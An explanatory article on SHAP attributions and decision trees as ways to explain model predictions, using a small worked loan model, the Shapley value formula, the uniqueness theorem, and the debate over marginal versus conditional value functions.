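# SHAP and Decision Trees as Ways to Explain Machine-Learning Predictions

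## What it means to explain a model's output

SHAP and decision trees are two ways to explain a machine-learning model's output. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a single output among the model's inputs, giving each input a numerical share. A decision tree is a model that reaches its output through a sequence of readable tests. Analysts also train decision trees to reproduce the outputs of models that people cannot read. Both methods are older than today's language models, and researchers now also propose them as substitutes for asking a language model why it gave an answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, for instance, contrasts SHAP, which a program computes from the model's behaviour, with the text that a language model produces when asked to explain itself.

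### A small loan model

In machine learning, a model is a rule that turns inputs into an output. A computer usually fits the rule to past cases, such as loans whose outcomes a bank already knows. Each input is called a feature, and the output for one case is called a prediction.

One example is a loan model small enough to write out in full. It has three yes/no features describing the applicant: high income, low debt, and long credit history. Its output is an estimated probability that the applicant will repay.

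| Income | Debt | Credit history | Repayment probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | long or short | 0.9 |
| high | not low | long or short | 0.5 |
| low | low or not | long | 0.5 |
| low | low or not | short | 0.1 |

All eight combinations of the three features are equally common, so the average output is 0.5. The model gives 0.9 for one applicant with a high income, low debt and a short history.

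A lender still has to turn that number into a decision by choosing a cutoff, which is not part of the model. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) set the cutoff for German loan records from the 1970s at a predicted risk of 0.25, partly to have enough refused applicants to study. Explaining where the 0.9 came from would not explain why a lender chose a particular cutoff.

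Anyone can trace the loan model's steps in the table. Most models in use are harder to follow. A black-box model has steps that are too many or too opaque for a person to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also applies the term to formulas that a company keeps secret, even simple ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again.

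The two kinds of black box that matter most here are tree ensembles and language models. A tree ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds or thousands. A person could read any one tree but could not keep track of them all combined. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) therefore lists ensembles alongside deep neural networks as standard examples of black boxes. A language model is a very large neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, points out that the model picks each token at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers.

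### Kinds of explanation

Rudin stresses that explanation, as the field uses the word, concerns how a model works and does not establish how the world works. For example, "a high income raised the output" describes a loan model, and it can be true even if people with high incomes do not repay more often. If the model uses a bad rule, a good explanation describes that rule accurately.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. In the loan model, the average output is 0.7 for applicants with a high income and 0.3 for those with a low income, a gap of 0.4. The gap is 0.2 for both debt and credit history. By this measure, income matters most, and debt and credit history matter equally.

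A local explanation concerns one prediction. If the applicant had a long history instead of a short one, the output would stay at 0.9, but without the low debt it would fall to 0.5. Debt therefore matters much more than history for this applicant, although the two matter equally across the population. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that global explanations mostly interest developers, validators and regulators, while a customer who wants to know about a credit decision needs a local one.

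People can read some models directly, such as the table above. An explanation that somebody adds to a model afterwards is called post hoc. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that a simple model is its own best explanation. For a complex model, they propose a simpler "explanation model" that approximates the original, so SHAP is a post hoc method. A decision tree that makes the prediction itself is a readable model, at least if it is short, but a surrogate tree, which an analyst trains on another model's outputs to describe that model, is a post hoc explanation.

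Researchers disagree about how well a readable model serves as its own explanation. Rudin holds that such models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, the weights some neural networks use to combine the parts of a text. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on them. The objection matters little for a table with four rows, but more as models grow. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and very sparse linear formulas, if any models qualify. He adds that a person may still be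 able to interpret each prediction of a larger tree by listing the tests that led to it.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Suppose a bank clerk tells the applicant that the model gave 0.9 because of ten years in the same job. This explanation is plausible but wholly unfaithful, since the loan model has no feature for employment. Conversely, if some other model had learned from its data that forms filed on a Tuesday go with repayment, "because the form came in on a Tuesday" would be faithful but would convince hardly anyone. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explicitly defines plausibility as independent of whether the prediction is right.

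Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot establish faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so the ratings measure plausibility.

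Researchers test faithfulness indirectly. For example, they may delete the inputs that an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Partly for this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always fail to match the model on some inputs, and it is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given purpose.

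A surrogate tree's fidelity, or how closely its outputs match those of the original model, is easier to measure than its faithfulness. But high fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, and Rudin illustrates this with models that predict rearrest. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a surrogate that used race could match the original's predictions fairly well. The surrogate would then have high fidelity even though its stated reason ("because this person is black") would be false of the original model.

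### Three answers to "why 0.9?"

An attribution is a number given to a feature as its share of one prediction. SHAP's answer for the applicant is a list of attributions. It starts from the base value, the model's expected output when no feature is known, which is 0.5 here:

- high income: +0.30
- low debt: +0.15
- short credit history: −0.05

The base value and the three attributions add up to 0.9. Each attribution is the amount by which learning that feature changes the expected output, starting from an applicant about whom nothing is known and averaging over the orders in which the features could be learned. This can differ from the effect of changing the feature. Without the low debt, the output would fall by 0.4, although the attribution for low debt is only +0.15. The attribution for a short history is −0.05 because a short history lowers the expected output while the income is unknown,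 not because a longer history would help this applicant.

A decision path is the series of tests that one input passes through in a tree, from the top to the leaf that holds the output. The loan model can be drawn as a tree, in which the applicant's path has two tests, high income and low debt, and ends at an output of 0.9. Giving this path as an explanation means claiming that these tests produced the output and that everyone who passes both gets 0.9, whatever else is true of them. Credit history does not appear because the tree tests it only for applicants with a low income. If the path came from a surrogate tree, the claim would be only that these tests reproduce another model's output.

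Given the applicant's details, a language model might answer with a paragraph like this: "The applicant combines a high income with low debt, which suggests that the repayments are affordable. The credit history is short and adds some uncertainty, but not enough to outweigh these strengths." A reader will take this as a claim that income and debt counted in the applicant's favour because they suggested the repayments were affordable, and that the short credit history counted slightly against. The paragraph contains no quantities, but it does give a reason, affordability, that appears in neither the attributions nor the decision path.

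What the paragraph explains depends on how it was produced. If the language model estimated the 0.9, the paragraph is a self-explanation, the text a language model produces when asked why it gave an output. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) uses the term this way for the reasons that ChatGPT and similar systems give along with their answers. If the loan model produced the 0.9 and the language model was given the SHAP attributions to put into prose, the same words would be a paraphrase of those attributions.

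### What can take the place of asking a language model

The proposal to use SHAP or decision trees instead of asking a language model can mean any of three arrangements. Each is used to answer a different question, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

One approach is to let the language model make the decision, then apply SHAP or a surrogate tree to explain it from outside. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, using records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender in the United States. They put 21 facts about a loan and its borrower into a prompt and asked three language models for the probability of full repayment and a brief explanation. They then ran SHAP on a sample of 250 loans, repeatedly querying each model with some of the facts replaced and recording how the probability changed. This gave them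 attributions for each model's predictions, which they could compare with the model's own explanations. A surrogate tree trained on the model's probabilities would serve the same purpose.

Another option is to have a different model make the decision instead of the language model. For high-stakes decisions generally, Rudin recommends using a model that people can read, so that no separate explanation is needed. AlMarri and colleagues also tested a model that could make the decision, a tree ensemble built with the program LightGBM. They compared the models by the chance that each would rank a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen defaulted one, where guessing gives 0.5. LightGBM reached 0.73 and the best language model 0.67. The language models were small ones from 2024 with no training on the loan data, so the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

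LightGBM is also probably not what Rudin is asking for. AlMarri and colleagues call it transparent and interpretable, but Molnar notes that boosted tree ensembles, the family it belongs to, do not generally count as interpretable. Replacing a language model with a short decision tree gives a lender readable decisions, whereas replacing it with an ensemble exchanges one black box for another, although SHAP takes much less computation on the ensemble. Neither replacement explains why the language model would have answered as it did.

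In the remaining arrangement, other programs make the prediction and compute the explanation, and the language model only puts that explanation into words. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call the language model in this role a "communicative interface" for people without technical training. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' system, a tree ensemble predicts a loan applicant's risk and a program computes the SHAP values. The language model then receives the three features with the largest values, the applicant's details and some averages for accepted applicants. One resulting letter gave the main obstacle as the length of the loan, which was 48 months, compared with an average of around 18 for accepted applicants.

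The SHAP values in such a text may misdescribe the model, and the prose may misdescribe the SHAP values. Van den Bulck and colleagues found plausible but false statements in the prose. These errors had caused differences between social groups, which a more faithful language model removed. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a way to check the prose. A language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the finished text, and the procedure compares these with the SHAP table and sends mismatches back for correction. This would detect a letter that presented a short credit history as an advantage, but not an invented reason such as affordability, because the table has no entry to compare it with.

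## The Shapley value and how SHAP uses it

SHAP's calculations are based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what players can earn by working together. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects, and people commonly use it to divide a joint payoff.

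Suppose Ann could earn 10 by herself and Ben could earn 20, but together they would earn 50. Ann adds 30 to what Ben would earn alone, and Ben adds 40 to what Ann would earn alone. They can't both be credited with these amounts, which total more than 50. Shapley's solution is to imagine the players joining one at a time and to credit each with what they add when they join. If Ann joins first, she adds 10 and Ben adds 40. If Ben joins first, he adds 20 and Ann adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives Ann 20 and Ben 30, which add up to 50. A player's Shapley value is the average amount they add over all the orders in which the players could join.

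For any number of players, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of players, S is a group that does not include player i, s is its size, and v(S) is what the group could earn on its own. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The bracket on the right is what player i adds by joining S.

The bracket on the left is the share of orders in which player i joins exactly the group S. There are n! orders. The members of S can arrive in s! orders before player i, and the remaining players can arrive in (n − s − 1)! orders afterwards. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each of the other players alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

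### Features as players

Lundberg and Lee treat the features as players and the model's expected output as the payoff. This requires a value function, which gives the expected output when only some features are known. They compute it by averaging the output over all inputs that share the known features. In the loan model, if we know only that the applicant has a high income, the expected output is 0.7, because half of such applicants get 0.9 and half get 0.5. If we know only that the credit history is short, the expected output is 0.4, because half of such applicants have a high income and average 0.7, and the other half have a low income and get 0.1.

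| Known about the applicant | Expected output |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 |
| high income | 0.7 |
| low debt | 0.6 |
| short history | 0.4 |
| high income, low debt | 0.9 |
| high income, short history | 0.7 |
| low debt, short history | 0.5 |
| all three | 0.9 |

In a cooperative game, a group with no members has a payoff of zero, so the payoff of each combination of features is its expected output minus the base value of 0.5. The three features can be added in six orders, and each order splits the total payoff of 0.4 differently.

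| Order of arrival | High income | Low debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, history | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| income, history, debt | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| debt, income, history | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0 |
| debt, history, income | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| history, income, debt | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| history, debt, income | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **+0.30** | **+0.15** | **−0.05** |

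The formula gives the same result with fewer terms. For income, the SHAP value is (1/3 × 0.2) + (1/6 × 0.3) + (1/6 × 0.3) + (1/3 × 0.4) = 0.30. The three SHAP values add up to 0.4, the difference between the applicant's prediction of 0.9 and the base value.

The rows differ because the features interact. Debt affects the output only when income is high, so low debt adds more once the income is known. A short history lowers the output only when income is low, so it changes nothing if considered after the high income and subtracts 0.1 if considered before it. If the model added a fixed amount for each feature, every row would be the same and no averaging would be needed.

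### Other methods of the same form

Shapley values were used to measure features before SHAP existed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) traces this use to Kruskal in 1987 and to Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001, who used them to divide the accuracy of a linear regression among its inputs. Later methods, including SHAP, divide a single prediction instead.

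Lundberg and Lee's contribution was partly to show that several existing methods produce explanations of one form. They call these additive feature attribution methods. Each gives an explanation model that starts from a base number and adds a fixed amount for every feature that is switched on. For the applicant, SHAP's explanation model is:

output ≈ 0.5 + 0.30 (high income) + 0.15 (low debt) − 0.05 (short history)

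Each bracket stands for 1 if the feature is switched on and 0 if it is off. With every feature on, the formula gives 0.9, as it should. With only income on, it gives 0.8, but the model's expected output is 0.7. An additive formula has no term for interactions, so it cannot match the loan model on every combination.

Lundberg and Lee fit six earlier methods into this form. They differ in what it means to switch a feature off.

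| Method | What happens to a feature that is off |
|---|---|
| LIME | a word's count becomes zero, or a patch of an image takes the average of neighbouring pixels |
| DeepLIFT | the feature takes a reference value chosen by the user |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | the feature takes the value zero |
| Shapley regression values | the analyst retrains the model without the feature |
| Shapley sampling values | the analyst averages the output over values from the training data |
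| Quantitative Input Influence | nearly the same as for Shapley sampling values |

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, is the closest of these to SHAP in how it works. It makes many altered copies of one input by switching some features off, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits an additive formula to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and penalising complicated formulas. DeepLIFT, which works on deep neural networks, passes contributions backwards through the layers so that they add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the actual input and a reference input.

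LIME fits the same form of additive formula as SHAP, but its designers chose its weights by judgement, and Lundberg and Lee point out that with those weights it does not recover the Shapley values. For the loan model, suppose an analyst fits an additive formula to the eight expected outputs above, halving the weight of a combination for each feature it leaves out. The best fit starts from 0.41 and gives +0.33 to income, +0.17 to debt and −0.03 to history. These amounts add up to 0.88, but the model's output was 0.9. Other weights yield the Shapley values exactly, and one way of computing SHAP uses them.

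The differences can be larger than this. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a forerunner of the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee (2016) compared the two sets of weights on a decision tree that used ten features and found that some estimated effects changed direction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six attribution methods across four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

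### Three properties

To choose among additive explanations, Lundberg and Lee set out three properties that they consider desirable.

Local accuracy requires the base number and the attributions to add up to the model's output for the input being explained. Lundberg and Lee define the base number as the output with every feature switched off. The LIME-style fit above fails this requirement because it adds up to 0.88 instead of the model's output.

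Missingness requires that a feature absent from the original input get an attribution of zero. If the applicant had left the credit history blank, and the model could handle a blank, credit history would get no share of the result. The property doesn't affect this applicant's attributions because all three features are present.

Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, the feature's attribution should not fall. Suppose the lender raised the output for applicants with high income and low debt from 0.9 to 1.0. Low debt would then add more in all six orders, and its SHAP value would rise from 0.15 to about 0.19. Under a method without this property, debt's attribution could fall even though the lender had made the model depend more on debt.

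### The uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee's main theorem is that only one additive explanation has all three properties, and that its attributions are the Shapley values. They derive it from a result that Peyton Young proved in 1985 about cooperative games. Each premise rules something out:

- Without local accuracy, a method could give every feature zero.
- Without missingness, it could give part of the credit to a feature that the input lacks.
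- Without consistency, it could split the 0.4 equally among the applicant's three features, regardless of what each one does.

The theorem also needs a fourth property, symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee left out. It requires two features to get equal attributions if they make the same contribution to every combination of the others. Young's result includes symmetry, and so does the 2016 forerunner. In the 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee argue that it is redundant because consistency implies it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample, a method that uses a single order of arrival instead of averaging over all of them. It is applied to a model with two features, whose output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. The features are interchangeable, but the method gives 2 to one and 1 to the other. Their Shapley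 values are 1.5 each.

Attributions computed from a single order also satisfy the other three properties in the loan model. If the lender always learned the income first, the debt next and the history last, the attributions would be +0.2, +0.2 and 0, as in the top row of the table. They add up to 0.4, and each can fall only if that feature's contribution falls.

*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a comment, extends the point to any weighted average of orders and gives a reason someone might want unequal weights. A doctor who suspects a broken arm almost always examines the patient before ordering an X-ray. The doctor learns a lot from the examination at that stage, but would learn little from it after the X-ray. SHAP gives both orders the same weight, so it can understate what the examination contributes in practice.

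For most uses, this correction to the theorem is no reason to distrust the numbers. Equal treatment of interchangeable features is easy to accept as a premise when nobody has a reason to prefer one order, and van Batenburg proves that the Shapley values are unique once it is added. His proof turns the model into a game by subtracting the base value, as above, and shows that the properties of explanations correspond to Young's properties of games. He also corrects the formula printed with the theorem, so that only features present in the input count as players. SHAP's results for the loan applicant stay the same, but they are not the only results that satisfy the theorem's requirements as originally stated, because a lender with a good reason to weight the orders differently could also satisfy them.

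Even with symmetry added, the theorem assumes two things that it does not justify. One is the additive form. An additive explanation cannot show that debt matters only at high incomes. That would need a different form, and the theorem does not establish which form is better.

The other choice is the value function. The theorem guarantees one set of attributions for each of the many possible value functions. If the lender compared the applicant with one person who had a low income, high debt and a short history, instead of with the average of everyone, the Shapley values would be +0.6, +0.2 and 0, from a base of 0.1. These values satisfy every premise just as well. Sarpong and Commey describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." The uniqueness theorem is therefore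 a good reason to use Shapley values once an analyst has defined the game, but it doesn't help the analyst define it.

### Tests in the 2017 paper

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP values match the way people assign credit. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them models simple enough to understand completely.

One model gave a sickness score of 5 to a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 to a patient with both, and 0 to a patient with neither. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. Measured from the score of 0, each symptom's Shapley value is 1, the average of the 5 it adds when it is counted first and the 3 it subtracts when it is counted second.

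Another 52 people read a story about three men who jointly earned a dollar for each question their top scorer got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earned $5. The Shapley value gives them $3, $2 and $0 respectively. The second man gets a share even though his score did not affect the final profit, because he arrives before the first man in half of the orders.

Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer in each setting with the output of SHAP and the rival methods, and they report that it agreed much more closely with SHAP. This evidence is modest because the samples were small, the most common answer leaves out how much people disagreed, and the tasks closely resemble the payoff-sharing problem that Shapley's method was built to solve. The test also assumes that a good explanation should agree with people who understand the model, so it measures plausibility.

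Another experiment came closer to testing faithfulness because it checked the attributions against what the network does. Lundberg and Lee took a neural network that recognises handwritten digits and used each method to find the pixels that made an image look like an 8 rather than a 3. They erased up to a fifth of the pixels and measured how far the network's output moved towards 3. Over 20 images, the output moved further with methods whose attributions were closer to the SHAP values. The experiment covered only one network and one kind of change.

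### From single predictions to the whole model

A SHAP value is a local explanation, but an analyst can compute one for every feature in every case and combine the results. The usual method is to ignore the signs and average the sizes, because otherwise increases and decreases can cancel. Across the loan model's eight kinds of applicant, they cancel exactly, so the signed values for each feature average zero. Averaging the sizes gives 0.20 for income and 0.10 each for debt and history, the same ranking as the comparison of average outputs in the previous section.

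Debt and history look alike in the averages, but their individual values depend on income. For applicants with a high income, debt raises or lowers the prediction by 0.15 and history by only 0.05. For applicants with a low income, the two figures are reversed. A chart of the individual values would show this pattern.

In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee made a chart of this kind for a model with 2,000 gradient-boosted trees, which used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They drew each person's attributions as a strip of coloured bars and arranged the strips side by side, with similar explanations together. Marital status was the strongest predictor. They took this as a sign that many people had reported a couple's joint income instead of their own.

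Such summaries describe how much the model's output varies with a feature, not how much the feature improves the model's accuracy. A feature could have large SHAP values in a model that predicts poorly. The older regression methods of Kruskal and of Lipovetsky and Conklin do address accuracy, because accuracy is the payoff they divide among the features.

### What a SHAP value does not measure

A SHAP value is not the change in output caused by altering the feature, as the applicant's low debt showed in the previous section. Altering her income alone would lower the output by 0.8, altering her debt alone would lower it by 0.4, and altering her credit history alone would not change it.

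The two sets of numbers have different uses because they are calculated differently. Changing one feature while holding the others fixed shows the practical effect of that change, but the effects need not add up to any meaningful total. Here they add up to 1.2, which is more than any probability can be. SHAP reveals the features one after another and credits each with the resulting change in the output, so its values always add up to the output minus the base value. Methods that alter one feature at a time do not have this property, which is called local accuracy.

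A SHAP value also does not measure a feature's effect in the world. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal analysis, which asks what would happen if somebody changed a feature. They write that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference population, and that interpreting these causally requires assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. In the census model, for example, marital status had a large influence on predictions. If Lundberg and Lee are right about joint incomes, this reflects how people filled in a form, and it would not follow that people who married would start to earn more.

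## What counts as removing a feature

Like most models, the loan model needs a value for every feature to produce an output, so it can't directly supply an expected output when only some of its three features are known. SHAP therefore has to fill in values for the features it treats as unknown, and the analyst has to decide where those values come from.

In the loan data used so far, knowing an applicant's income did not help predict their credit history. Sarpong and Commey note that the two most common ways of filling in values agree only when features are independent in this way. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) consider independence very rare in real data.

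### Three rules

Under the fixed-baseline rule, the analyst picks one reference input, and every unknown feature takes its value from that input. Suppose the reference is an applicant with a low income, high debt and a short history. If we know only that another applicant has a high income, we run the model on a high income, high debt and a short history.

The marginal rule uses background data, such as a sample of past applicants. For each past applicant, a program replaces the known features with the values of the person whose prediction it is explaining, then runs the model. It averages the outputs across all the past applicants. The rule doesn't check whether the resulting combinations of features are realistic.

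The conditional rule, which the previous section used, averages only over background applicants who share the known values.

In symbols, let x be the input to explain, S the set of known features, b the reference input, and X a random draw from the background data:

- fixed baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)
- marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

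The names of these rules vary between papers. Many researchers call the marginal rule "interventional", because it overwrites the model's inputs, and call the conditional rule "observational". However, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a different rule, which draws feature values according to a causal diagram of the features.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule but approximated it with the marginal rule, which is much easier to compute. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree ensembles, use the marginal rule by default and also offer a path-dependent option, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). However, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional rule as the standard one. A reader therefore can't tell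 from the term "SHAP values" alone which rule was used.

### A loan example with linked features

Suppose that income and credit history always agree in the lender's background data. Everyone with a high income has a long history, and everyone with a low income has a short one. Debt is independent of both. The model is the same as before, but only four kinds of applicant now exist, all equally common:

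| Income | Debt | Credit history | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | long | 0.9 |
| high | not low | long | 0.5 |
| low | low | short | 0.1 |
| low | not low | short | 0.1 |

The average output is 0.4. An applicant with a high income, low debt and a long history gets 0.9, so there is 0.5 to divide among the three features.

| Known about the applicant | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
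| nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| high income | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| low debt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| long history | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| high income, low debt | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| high income, long history | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| low debt, long history | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| all three | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The rules give different results only when the history is known and the income is not. Under the conditional rule, a long history implies a high income, so the average covers only people with high incomes. Under the marginal rule, the program keeps the long history and draws incomes from everyone. Half the time, this pairs a long history with a low income. The model returns 0.5 for that combination, but no one in the background data has it.

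Averaging over the six orders gives these SHAP values:

| Rule | High income | Low debt | Long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| marginal | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| conditional | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.17 |

The conditional values are each exactly one sixth. Income and history get equal credit because either one reveals the other.

The marginal rule also has two versions. The calculation above takes all the missing values from the same past applicant, so a drawn income and a drawn history are still consistent. A program could instead draw each missing value separately. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that the two versions can give different totals. Here, separate draws would raise the base value from 0.4 to 0.5, because even that average would include impossible applicants. The attributions would become +0.20, +0.15 and +0.05.

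### How each rule can mislead

Suppose the lender edits the model so that it outputs 0.1 for everyone with a low income, even those with a long history. No real applicant has both a low income and a long history, so the edit changes nobody's output. But the marginal attributions change from 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 to 0.35, 0.15 and 0.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* treats this sensitivity as a serious defect. Training data provide little guidance about combinations of feature values that never occur, so a model's outputs for them can be close to arbitrary. In the paper's example, one of a model's three features is the product of the other two, so drawing it independently of them will almost always give an inconsistent input. Somebody can also exploit this weakness by building a model that discriminates among real applicants but looks harmless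 under marginal SHAP.

The conditional rule has the opposite problem. It gives credit history one sixth of a point, the same as income, even though the edited model never uses credit history. This happens because the rule averages only over applicants who exist, and both versions of the model make the same predictions for them.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) reduces the problem to two features. In loan terms, a model outputs 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and uses nothing else. Half of all applicants have a high income, and credit history is a perfect copy of income. For an applicant with a high income, the conditional rule gives 0.25 each to income and credit history, while the marginal rule gives 0.5 to income and nothing to credit history.

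Copied features also make conditional values depend on which features the analyst lists. If the analyst explains the edited model using only income and debt, income gets 0.35 and debt gets 0.15. Adding history to the list lowers income's value to 0.17 and raises debt's to 0.17, although the model and the applicant are the same. Income and history together then get 0.33, not the 0.35 that income got alone. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* warns that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different figures. It calls the choice between the two rules a catch-22.

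### Arguments over the right rule

Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional rule mainly because it can give credit to features the model doesn't use. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional rule gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. They worry that an auditor who sees credit assigned to a forbidden feature will wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

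Sundararajan and Najmi also found a problem with detailed data. If no one else in the records has an applicant's exact income, that income identifies the applicant, and the conditional average is the model's output for that applicant. If every one of the applicant's values is unique, whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. An analyst can avoid this by averaging over similar people instead of exact matches, but Sundararajan and Najmi see no clear way to decide how similar those people should be.

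"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" favors a fixed baseline. It proves that this is the only method with a certain set of properties, one of which is that an unused feature gets zero. Unlike the 2017 theorem, this result covers the choice of value function, but it doesn't determine which baseline to use. The paper also acknowledges that mixing an input with a baseline can produce unrealistic cases, such as a photograph with some pixels replaced by black.

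Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule with a causal argument. They distinguish an applicant's real features from the values entered into the program. An applicant's real income and credit history may be linked, but each entry can be changed without changing the others. Because the entries cause the output, we can measure an entry's influence by setting it and leaving the rest as they usually are, which amounts to the marginal rule. On this view, the marginal rule is the correct definition, although Lundberg and Lee used it only to approximate the conditional averages. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP by estimating those averages more accurately.

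Aas and colleagues were among those doing so. They argue that SHAP should use what the known features reveal about the unknown ones, and that ignoring this connection can produce completely wrong explanations. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports a related argument that only the conditional rule is consistent with the axioms of probability. Someone who knows that long histories always go with high incomes, and learns that an applicant has a long history, should expect an output of 0.7. Expecting 0.6 would ignore part of what they know.

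The conditional distributions are usually unknown, and there is one for each combination of known features. With 28 features, there are about 268 million combinations. Aas and colleagues estimated these distributions in several ways, for instance by assuming that the features follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, or by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the one they were explaining. In one simulation with ten features, their best method had an average error of 0.199, compared with 1.182 for the marginal version.

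They then applied their method to a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the same group of features was the largest reason for a higher predicted risk under their method and for a lower predicted risk under the marginal version. A bank could therefore give this customer opposite explanations depending on which version it used, and the customer would never see that choice.

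These simulations can't settle which rule is right. Aas and colleagues measured error against the exact conditional values, so the marginal rule was bound to do badly when features were correlated. Janzing and colleagues' experiments favoured the marginal rule, but they used linear models and took each feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the value the marginal rule gives. Both sets of experiments show how much the rules' results can differ, and the first also shows which estimators work best once someone has chosen the conditional rule.

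Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" because they describe how the model responds to its inputs, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they also reflect how the features are related in the data.

For the first case, they trained a linear model to predict defaults in the LendingClub loan records. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, reset the top-ranked features to their averages one at a time, and recorded how much the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is how much the output would change if that feature were reset to its average. The result still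 shows why an applicant who wants a different decision should prefer marginal values, since a conditional explanation could lead them to change a feature that the model doesn't use.

For the second case, they used gene activity measured in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on only 40 of 1,000 genes, chosen at random. They then fitted a linear model of a kind that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because genes that the model had dropped could still get credit. A researcher choosing genes for further tests cares about the biology, not about which of several similar genes the model happened to keep.

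However, Chen and colleagues recovered the genes about as well with marginal values by fitting a model that spreads its weight across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

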